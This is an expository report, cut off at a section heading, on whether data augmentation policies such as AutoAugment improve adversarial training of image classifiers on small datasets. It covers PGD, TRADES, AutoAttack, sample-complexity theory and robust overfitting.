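# Data augmentation for adversarial training on small datasets

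## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and augmentation policies

Adversarial training aims to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from altering a classifier's answer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a network trained in the usual way classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack had adjusted the pixels. An attacker uses the network itself to compute which pixel changes increase its error fastest. Adversarial training runs the same kind of attack on the training images and trains the network to label the altered images correctly.

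Adversarial training needs more images than ordinary training, and many people who want a robust classifier have few. In ordinary training, the usual remedy is data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image in ways that keep its label correct, such as mirroring, rotating or recolouring it. Since 2018, researchers have published strong augmentation policies, such as the well-known AutoAugment, that considerably raise the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, but it is much less clear that these policies help in adversarial training.

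### The objective and the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The network's weights are $\theta$. The loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, increases as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The perturbation $\delta$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every $\delta$ whose entries all lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and pixel values scaled from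 0 to 1. The perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit because it bounds the largest single change.

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on it, which is why the formulation is attractive. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so the standard method approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

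$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ then pulls any entry that has strayed beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to the limit. The counter $k$ numbers the steps, and $\delta^{(0)}$ is a random point within the limit. (Despite its name the procedure climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss.)

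PGD could in principle stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This is decent evidence that one random start is enough for training, but weaker evidence that PGD is enough for testing, as later work showed.

### One image through one training step

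The training program first augments each CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels on each side. The baseline augmentation mirrors the image half the time, pads it by four pixels on each side and cuts out a 32-by-32 window at a random position. A stronger policy would also shear or recolour the image.

The program then attacks the augmented image while holding the weights fixed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Finally, the program adds the resulting perturbation to the augmented image, computes the loss against the label "frog", and adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the batch. Each time the same photograph is used again, it gets a new augmentation, random start and attack on the updated network.

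The theoretical justification for the weight update is Danskin's theorem, which implies that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Common network components break those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the practical justification is experimental. In the runs by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, and their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same wide architecture reached 95.2% on unperturbed images after ordinary training.

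Augmentation is applied before the attack, so the perturbation limit applies around the augmented image. Augmentation itself has no such limit, and a colour shift can move pixel values by many times 8/255. The network therefore has to learn stable answers around images that may look quite unlike the test images, which are not augmented. Each training step computes seven gradients for the attack and then one to update the weights, so training a network, or trying out many augmentation policies, takes roughly eight times as much computation as it would with ordinary training.

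### The TRADES loss

Much of the work on augmentation uses a different loss, TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary that some permitted perturbation carries them across. Training can then put a separate weight on each part. In the notation of Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, the loss for one image is

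$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network produces for $x$, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy against the true label, $x'$ is an attacked copy of $x$, and $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The first term rewards correct answers on unattacked images. The second penalises predictions that move under attack, whatever the label is. The attack inside TRADES accordingly maximises the divergence, and it has to begin from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at $x'=x$ the divergence is zero and so is its gradient.

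The number $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unperturbed images. When they raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. A new augmentation policy that raises robust accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy may therefore achieve no more than increasing $\beta$ would.

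### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier gets right. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share that it gets right under every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a weak attack can miss perturbations that cause errors and so overstate the model's robustness.

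Plain PGD is often too weak to measure robust accuracy reliably. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that it rounds to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by a large constant can therefore make PGD fail without changing any of the network's decisions. One CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD that still used the cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under a fuller set of attacks.

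That fuller set is AutoAttack. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same procedure with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients at all.

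An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. The attacks need no tuning, so two laboratories that test the same model get nearly the same robust accuracy, and researchers cannot weaken the test of their own defence by accident.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one of them, and the gap was more than ten points for 13. Accuracy fell less for sound methods, from 47.04% to 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.43% to 53.08% for TRADES. A three-point drop still matters because the gain from a good augmentation is often no larger.

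The RobustBench leaderboard has used AutoAttack as its standard evaluation since 2020. It admits only classifiers that AutoAttack can evaluate reliably, so they must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time and run no optimisation while classifying. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers and found that the 98 CIFAR-10 entries at $\epsilon = 8/255$ average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust entry reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. On average, the entries' clean accuracy is 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 17.47 points. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class but also ten times as many classes, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

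### The augmentation policies

The flip and the padded crop form the baseline for comparing all other augmentations. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) tested three simple, common additions to this baseline in adversarial training: Cutout, MixUp and CutMix. Cutout blanks out a random patch of the image, typically 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR-10. MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% frog and 30% truck is labelled 70% frog and 30% truck. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label according to the area each image occupies. MixUp alters nearly every pixel, whereas Cutout and CutMix change only those inside the patch or rectangle.

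*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) starts with 16 operations, including shearing, rotation, colour inversion, contrast changes and Cutout. A sub-policy is a sequence of two operations, each with its own probability and strength. One that its search found for photographs of house numbers shears the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. This sub-policy applies both changes 72% of the time and neither 2% of the time.

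Cubuk and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small recurrent network, the controller, to find good combinations. The controller proposed a policy of five sub-policies, a small classifier was trained with that policy, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out images became the controller's reward. After about 15,000 proposals per dataset, they merged the five best policies into a final one of 25 sub-policies. Training with the final policy applies one of the 25, chosen at random, to each image. The CIFAR-10 search took about 5,000 GPU hours. It favoured colour operations, while the search on house numbers favoured shearing and inversion, which almost never appeared in good CIFAR-10 policies. Both searches rewarded only clean accuracy and involved no attacks, so there is no particular reason to expect the resulting policies to suit adversarial training.

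Even in ordinary training, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the learned details. When Cubuk and colleagues randomised the probabilities and strengths in the CIFAR-10 policy, a large network's error rose from 2.6% to 3.0%, still well below the 3.9% with baseline augmentation. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) eliminated the separate search. It applies $N$ operations to each image, each chosen at random from a list of 14, all with the same strength $M$. The user tries a handful of values for $N$ and $M$ and keeps the best. On CIFAR-10, the same large network reached 97.3% accuracy with RandAugment, against 97.4% with AutoAugment.

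*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) also removes RandAugment's two tuned numbers, applying a single random operation to each image at a random strength between 0 and 30. With a widened set of strengths, it matched or beat methods that need more computation on most benchmarks. It reached 84.33% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.3% for RandAugment and 82.9% for AutoAugment with the same network. Avoiding tuning is a practical advantage when there are few images, because tuning requires holding some of them out.

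### Robustness to corruptions is a different property

AutoAugment has a reputation for improving robustness, which it deserves for corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. Benchmarks for these corruptions measure average accuracy over many kinds and severities, and as Croce and colleagues point out, no attacker is trying to change the model's decision. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack concerns the worst change to an image within a tight limit, whereas corruptions have no such limit and are often plainly visible.

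Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 test images. An ordinary network with baseline augmentation averaged 77% accuracy over 15 corruptions. Ordinary training with AutoAugment raised the average to 86%, even though they had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations, which would have overlapped with the test. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 88%. AutoAugment did slightly worse than the baseline only on pixelated images.

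An adversarially trained network averaged 81% on the same test. It beat the ordinary network under Gaussian blur, with 82%, but scored 73% in fog, where the ordinary network scored 90%. Robustness to attacks evidently does not ensure robustness to corruptions such as fog, so a claim that a policy "improves robustness" means little unless the reader knows whether the test involved an attacker.

### What counts as a small dataset

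Authors use "low data" in two ways. Some mean a small part of a standard dataset, as in the AutoAugment experiments, where Cubuk and colleagues trained on 4,000 images from CIFAR-10 or 1,000 house numbers from SVHN. Others mean a full dataset with few images per class. Addepalli and colleagues, for example, describe CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, as a low-data scenario.

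| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |
| SVHN, core set | 10 | 73,257 | about 7,300 on average |
| Imagenette | 10 | 9,469 | about 950 on average |

The two usages can pose different problems even when the number of images per class is similar. The 4,000-image version of CIFAR-10 has about 400 images per class, close to CIFAR-100's 500. But a network trained on CIFAR-100 can learn edges, textures and backgrounds from all 50,000 images, while one trained on the reduced CIFAR-10 has only 4,000 to learn from. Results on the full CIFAR-100 are therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when the whole training set is small.

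There is good evidence that strong augmentation helps ordinary training on small datasets. With the 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAugment cut the error of a large network from 18.8% to 14.1%, a gain of 4.7 points against 1.3 on the full dataset. With 1,000 SVHN images, it cut the error from 13.2% to 8.2%. Cutout alone was harmless on the full SVHN but raised the error on the small version to 32.5%, so a policy that suits plentiful data can do serious damage when data are scarce. In the RandAugment experiments, smaller training sets gained more from augmentation, up to 3.0 points against 1.5 for larger ones, yet the best strength $M$ fell as the set shrank. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that heavily distorting a few images may leave too little signal relative to noise.

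Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while it still rises on the training images. More varied data should help against this, but the network already has a harder task than in standard training, and strong augmentation makes it harder still. Rebuffi and colleagues list three earlier studies that tried augmentation beyond the baseline in adversarial training and found no gain in robustness. For someone with only a few thousand images, the main questions are whether a strong policy can raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack above what baseline augmentation gives without lowering clean accuracy too much, and whether that gain grows or disappears as the dataset gets smaller.

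## Why adversarial training needs more data than standard training

The best evidence that robustness needs more data is a theorem about an artificial problem. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task in which one labelled example can be enough for accurate classification, but robust classification needs a number of examples that grows with the size of the image. They then found a similar gap on real images. Their model is also simple enough that we can use it to work out when an augmented image can replace a new one.

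### One example is enough without an attacker

In the Gaussian model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers. There are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a single unknown vector $\theta^\star$, the class mean, describes both of them. To produce an example, toss a fair coin for the label $y$, take $y\theta^\star$, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry:

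$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^\star,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^\star\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

The length condition means that the entries of $\theta^\star$ have a typical size of 1. Multiplying each example by its label gives a noisy copy of $\theta^\star$, whichever class the example is from, so the natural way to learn is to average these copies into $\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The classifier then predicts the sign of the inner product $\langle \hat w, x\rangle$.

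Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$ for a certain constant $c$, a classifier trained on a single example has an error of at most 1% with high probability. The classifier works even when the noise in each entry is larger than the signal, because the signal adds up across entries and contributes about $d$ to the score. The noise terms are as often positive as negative, so they largely cancel and contribute only about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$.

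An attacker who can shift every entry by $\epsilon$ is much more harmful than random noise because all the shifts lower the score, by a total of $\epsilon\sum_j|\hat w_j|$. After one training example, $\hat w$ is mostly noise and its entries are about $\sigma$ in size, so the attacker removes roughly $\epsilon\sigma d$, which is more than the whole signal once $\epsilon$ exceeds $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in $\hat w$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal then exceeds what the attacker removes when $n$ is larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, this threshold is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

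### The theorem

Schmidt and colleagues made this argument rigorous in both directions. For $\sigma \le c_1 d^{1/4}$ and $\frac14 d^{-1/4} \le \epsilon \le \frac14$, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

$$n \ \ge\ c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

For an even smaller $\epsilon$, one example is enough. The lower bound covers every possible learning algorithm, including neural networks of any size. Let $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$ and let each entry of $\theta^\star$ come from a standard Gaussian. Then the expected robust error is at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$, practically a coin toss, if

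$$n \ \le\ c_2\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} .$$

The two bounds match up to constants and a logarithmic factor, so for a fixed $\epsilon$, robustness requires about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples.

The proof of the lower bound depends on how much $n$ examples reveal about $\theta^\star$. The best estimate is the average $\hat w$ shrunk towards zero, $\mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\hat w$, with equal uncertainty in every direction. Given only those examples, a new image of class $+1$ follows a Gaussian centred on $\mu'$, and a new image of class $-1$ follows a Gaussian with the same covariance centred on $-\mu'$. If no entry of $\mu'$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker can subtract $\mu'$ from the positive images and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart, and the attacker doesn't need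 to know which classifier is used. Preventing this attack requires enough examples to push the magnitude of some entries of $\mu'$ above $\epsilon$.

### What it means for 3,072 dimensions

The theorem establishes only how fast the number of examples needed grows with the dimension $d$, so it does not show that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier needs 55 times as many images. That figure is roughly $\sqrt d$ for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3{,}072$. The appendix gives explicit constants. At $\epsilon = \frac14$ the upper bound is $64\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, or 222 examples, and it assumes very mild noise. The lower bound is $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$. Even with the largest $\sigma$ for which the appendix guarantees 1% error from one example, this is far less than one example at 3,072 dimensions, and it would reach one only above a hundred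 billion dimensions.

A direct calculation gives a better idea of the sizes involved. It is new here and does not come from the paper. Suppose that every entry of $\theta^\star$ is $+1$ or $-1$. When $d$ is large, sums over the entries are close to their averages, and the robust error of the averaging classifier is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1-\epsilon\,m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}\right), \qquad m = \mathbb{E}\left|1+\tfrac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g\right|,$$

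where $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the clean error. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sigma = 4.83$, chosen so that one example gives a clean error of 1%, the results are:

| Examples | Clean error | Robust error, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Robust error, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 18% | 91% |
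| 5 | below 0.01% | 0.6% | 41% |
| 14 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.9% |

The robust classifier needs 5 or 14 times as much data as the ordinary one to reach the same 1% error, depending on the attacker's strength $\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is a fraction of a typical entry of the class mean, so its values are not comparable with 8/255 on real pixels.

### The same gap on real images

Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images when its additional images are included. They trained with PGD at several perturbation limits, tested with a 20-step PGD attack, and kept the best result for each subset size across all training limits and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, the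 only dataset with enough images to show a plateau, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, their network learned to classify nearly every attacked training image correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, compared with a clean test accuracy of about 87%. The network therefore had ample capacity to be robust on the images it had seen, but that robustness did not generalize well to new ones. On MNIST, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was small, and robust accuracy was around 90%.

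Their explanation for MNIST is that its pixels are nearly all black or white. In a second artificial model, where every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values erases any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is then enough again. A fixed thresholding layer at the front of the network applies the same idea to real images. It considerably reduced the number of images needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. The amount of extra data that robustness requires therefore depends on both the images and the classifier's design.

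### When an augmented copy counts as a new example

The lower bound assumes that the learner has no prior information about $\theta^\star$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that such information could get around the bound, and they cite convolution and pooling as examples already built into network designs. Augmentation is another way to supply it. Adding mirrored images to the training set, for example, builds in the assumption that a mirrored frog is as good an example of a frog as the original. The short derivation below, also new to this report, calculates how much that assumption helps in the Gaussian model.

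Let $T$ be the horizontal flip, which swaps each entry $j$ with its mirror entry $j'$. Put the flipped copy of every training image into the average alongside the original:

$$\hat w_T = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\frac{x_i + T x_i}{2}$$

If the flip is a true symmetry, so that $T\theta^\star = \theta^\star$, the average of $\hat w_T$ over possible training sets is still $\theta^\star$. Each entry averages the noise from two different pixels, so its variance falls from $\sigma^2/n$ to $\sigma^2/(2n)$, as if there were $2n$ images. The variance would not fall for a pixel that the flip leaves in place, but an image 32 pixels wide has no middle column, so every pixel moves. In the table above, adding a mirrored copy of the single example moves the classifier from the first row to the second, and at $\epsilon = 0.25$ the robust error falls from 49% to about 18%. The clean error could fall by only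 one percentage point. This difference is the best theoretical reason to hope that augmentation helps adversarial training more than standard training.

A family of $k$ transformations that are all true symmetries can multiply the effective number of images by at most $k$, however many epochs the training runs. Flipping, for example, can at most double the data, because flipping an image twice returns the original.

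If the flip is not a true symmetry, the average of $\hat w_T$ is $(\theta^\star + T\theta^\star)/2$ instead of $\theta^\star$, and more images do not remove the difference. For one entry, the expected squared error changes as follows:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{without flips}} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{(\theta^\star_j-\theta^\star_{j'})^2}{4}}_{\text{bias}}$$

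The flip reduces the error as long as $n < 2\sigma^2/(\theta^\star_j-\theta^\star_{j'})^2$. With the same noise as in the table and mirrored entries that differ by 0.5, the limit is about 190 images, and beyond it the flip increases the error. Squared error understates the harm in the extreme case where the two entries are $+1$ and $-1$, because averaging them gives zero and the pixel then provides the classifier with no information at any sample size.

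On this account, an approximate symmetry should help most when images are scarce, because noise is then the bigger problem. The RandAugment experiments with standard training partly contradict this: smaller training sets gained more from augmentation but did best with weaker distortions. A neural network has to fit each distorted image separately rather than average its training images. The derivation helps explain why augmentation can replace data, but it does not predict how much any particular policy will help.

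### Robust overfitting

A network trained on too few images for its task is likely to overfit, and adversarially trained networks overfit in a distinctive way. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack jumped to 56.8% just after the first learning-rate drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training.

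The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The robust accuracies below are for PGD training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
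| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Except on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, so measuring only clean accuracy would miss the problem. The ImageNet figures come from further training an existing model and fluctuate widely between epochs.

Rice and colleagues ruled out several simple causes of this overfitting. TRADES overfits as well, with robust accuracy falling from 55.0% at its best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. Smoother learning-rate schedules smooth the curve but do not prevent overfitting, and their best checkpoints are worse. Smaller networks do not prevent it either. The gap between the best and final checkpoints persists at every width they tested, and wider networks are more robust at both.

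They also tested augmentation with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the best checkpoint had 53.3% robust accuracy. Cutout, at the best patch size tested, also peaked at 53.3% and ended at 51.2%. MixUp peaked at 53.7% and ended at 50.9%. Weaker settings did not prevent robust accuracy from declining late in training, and stronger ones limited learning throughout. Both augmentations reduced the late decline, but neither raised the peak appreciably, so stopping early did as well. If augmented copies had been as useful as new images, the peak should have risen, as it did in the same study when they added many extra photographs.

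### Why the robustness is lost

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network after the peak. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from the odd fact that clean accuracy survives. They describe a classifier that would behave in just this way:

$$f_{\mathcal S}(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within } \epsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

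Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary classifier that is accurate but fragile. The classifier $f_{\mathcal S}$ has memorised the correct label throughout the region the attacker can reach around each training image, so its robust training accuracy is perfect. New images almost never fall inside these regions, and outside them $f_{\mathcal S}$ is exactly as fragile as $f_{\text{clean}}$.

Li and Li proved that if the two classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart and a network of moderate size can classify clean images, about $ND$ additional parameters are enough to memorise $N$ training images of dimension $D$ in this way, up to logarithmic factors. A robust classifier can, in the worst case, require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$. They also showed that adversarial training of a small two-layer network on artificial data ends in the memorising solution. Photographs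 may be nothing like the worst case, but the linear growth in $N$ matters for small datasets. With a tenth of the images, memorisation needs only a tenth of the extra parameters, and a standard network has more than enough. Augmentation should counter memorisation by giving the network a different set of regions in every epoch.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports evidence consistent with this explanation. It tracks individual test images that a network classified robustly at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The network still labels these images correctly when they are not attacked, but the margin around them has shrunk, which the paper attributes to the network fitting noise in the training set.

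*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers a different explanation. Some visual features are shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network tell a truck from a frog, but they also raise the truck's score for "car", and under the usual training label any score for "car" counts as an error. Early in training, the network uses shared features because they help reduce a large loss. Later, it reduces the loss further by replacing them with features unique to one class, which leaves it with fewer other features to use when an attacker disrupts those unique ones.

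To test this, Wei and colleagues measured which internal features contributed to each class's score on attacked images and added up the similarity between classes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. With a perturbation limit of only 2/255, the network barely overfitted and kept the shared features. It also kept them when a second network supplied graded labels in place of all-or-nothing ones. These results are correlations, but Wei and colleagues also prove that in a three-class linear model, a large enough $\epsilon$ drives the weight on shared features to zero even though keeping them would improve robustness.

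*On robust overfitting* (2023) examines the attacks instead of the features. Because the attack depends on the current weights, the network effectively trains on different images at every stage. The paper reports that the perturbations become smaller and their directions more scattered as training goes on, and it derives a bound under which this scatter makes generalisation harder. This would explain why the problem worsens over time even though the original photographs stay the same.

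Other recent work goes back to the shortage of data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) puts the blame on statistical error, the difference between a finite sample and the distribution behind it, which the usual training objective ignores. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that overfitting forces a gap between robust training loss and robust test loss. Let $\nu^2$ be the part of the squared loss that no predictor can remove because the labels themselves are noisy, $\hat R$ the clean training loss, $\rho$ the attack radius, and $L$ a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Then

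$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \ \ge\ \nu^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

A smooth network that fits its training labels more closely than the noise allows must do worse on new data. However, this bound is largest at $\rho = 0$, where there is no attack. It gives a reason to expect overfitting in general but does not explain why adversarial training overfits so much more than standard training.

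These explanations can all be partly right, but they imply different remedies. If memorisation is the cause, any augmentation that keeps varying the images should help. If the network discards shared features because the labels are all-or-nothing, geometric and colour changes don't address the cause, and methods that soften the labels should help more.

### When more data makes things worse

Two theoretical papers seem to contradict this. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that the difference in clean test loss between a robust and an ordinary model trained on the same data can widen with more data, in some cases indefinitely. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) showed in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that more data can also increase the robust model's clean test loss itself.

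Both use a Gaussian model much like the one above, with a mean of $\mu$ for each feature, but they train with the linear loss $-y\langle w, x\rangle$ and cap the size of each weight. Under that loss, the robust model uses a feature only if its average over the training set is larger than $\epsilon$, because an attacker can cancel a smaller average. Suppose the true mean $\mu$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. With few examples, noise often pushes the training average above $\epsilon$, so the model uses the feature, usually with the correct sign. As the number of examples grows, the average approaches $\mu$ and the model stops using the feature, which is correct against an attacker but lowers clean performance.

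What happens therefore depends on how $\epsilon$ compares with the strength of the signal. Min and colleagues found three patterns when all features are equally strong:

- If $\epsilon$ is well below $\mu$, every additional example lowers the clean loss.
- If $\epsilon$ is slightly below $\mu$, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as $\epsilon$ approaches $\mu$.
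- If $\epsilon$ equals or exceeds $\mu$, the loss rises with every example beyond a certain number.

The gap that Chen and colleagues studied can grow temporarily even under a weak attacker. By their formula, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the gap widens until the training set has at least 5 examples for $\epsilon = 0.5$ and at least 18 for $\epsilon = 0.9$, and it eventually closes in both cases.

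None of this conflicts with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, who measured robust error and kept $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the typical signal or less. The results in which more data does harm concern loss on unattacked images, and mostly a loss that keeps falling as scores grow, even after the answer is correct. Min and colleagues proved a similar result for plain classification error, but in a two-dimensional toy problem that they call unlikely to suit real data. They also saw the effect in experiments with support vector machines and linear regression. There is little reason to expect that more training images would make a CIFAR-10 classifier less robust at 8/255.

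Halving an image's contrast before the attack also halves the pixel differences that the network relies on, so the same $\epsilon$ is twice as large relative to the signal. Faint features that the attack could not erase in the original photograph can become weak enough for it to erase in the augmented copy, and the network then learns to ignore them.

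## How to test whether a policy has helped

A policy has helped if it produces a more robust network than baseline augmentation could have produced from the same images with the same care. Many published gains fail on the second half of that condition. A sound test takes these steps in order:

1. Tune the baseline. Give training with flips and padded crops as many trial settings as the new policy gets, and stop it early.
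2. Set validation images aside before training starts, and take them from the small dataset itself.
3. Choose the policy's strength and each network's checkpoint on those validation images alone.
4. Run AutoAttack on the chosen checkpoint and on the final one, over the whole test set, and save the result for every image.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. Repeat everything on several random subsets of the data, with the same subsets for every policy.

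### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

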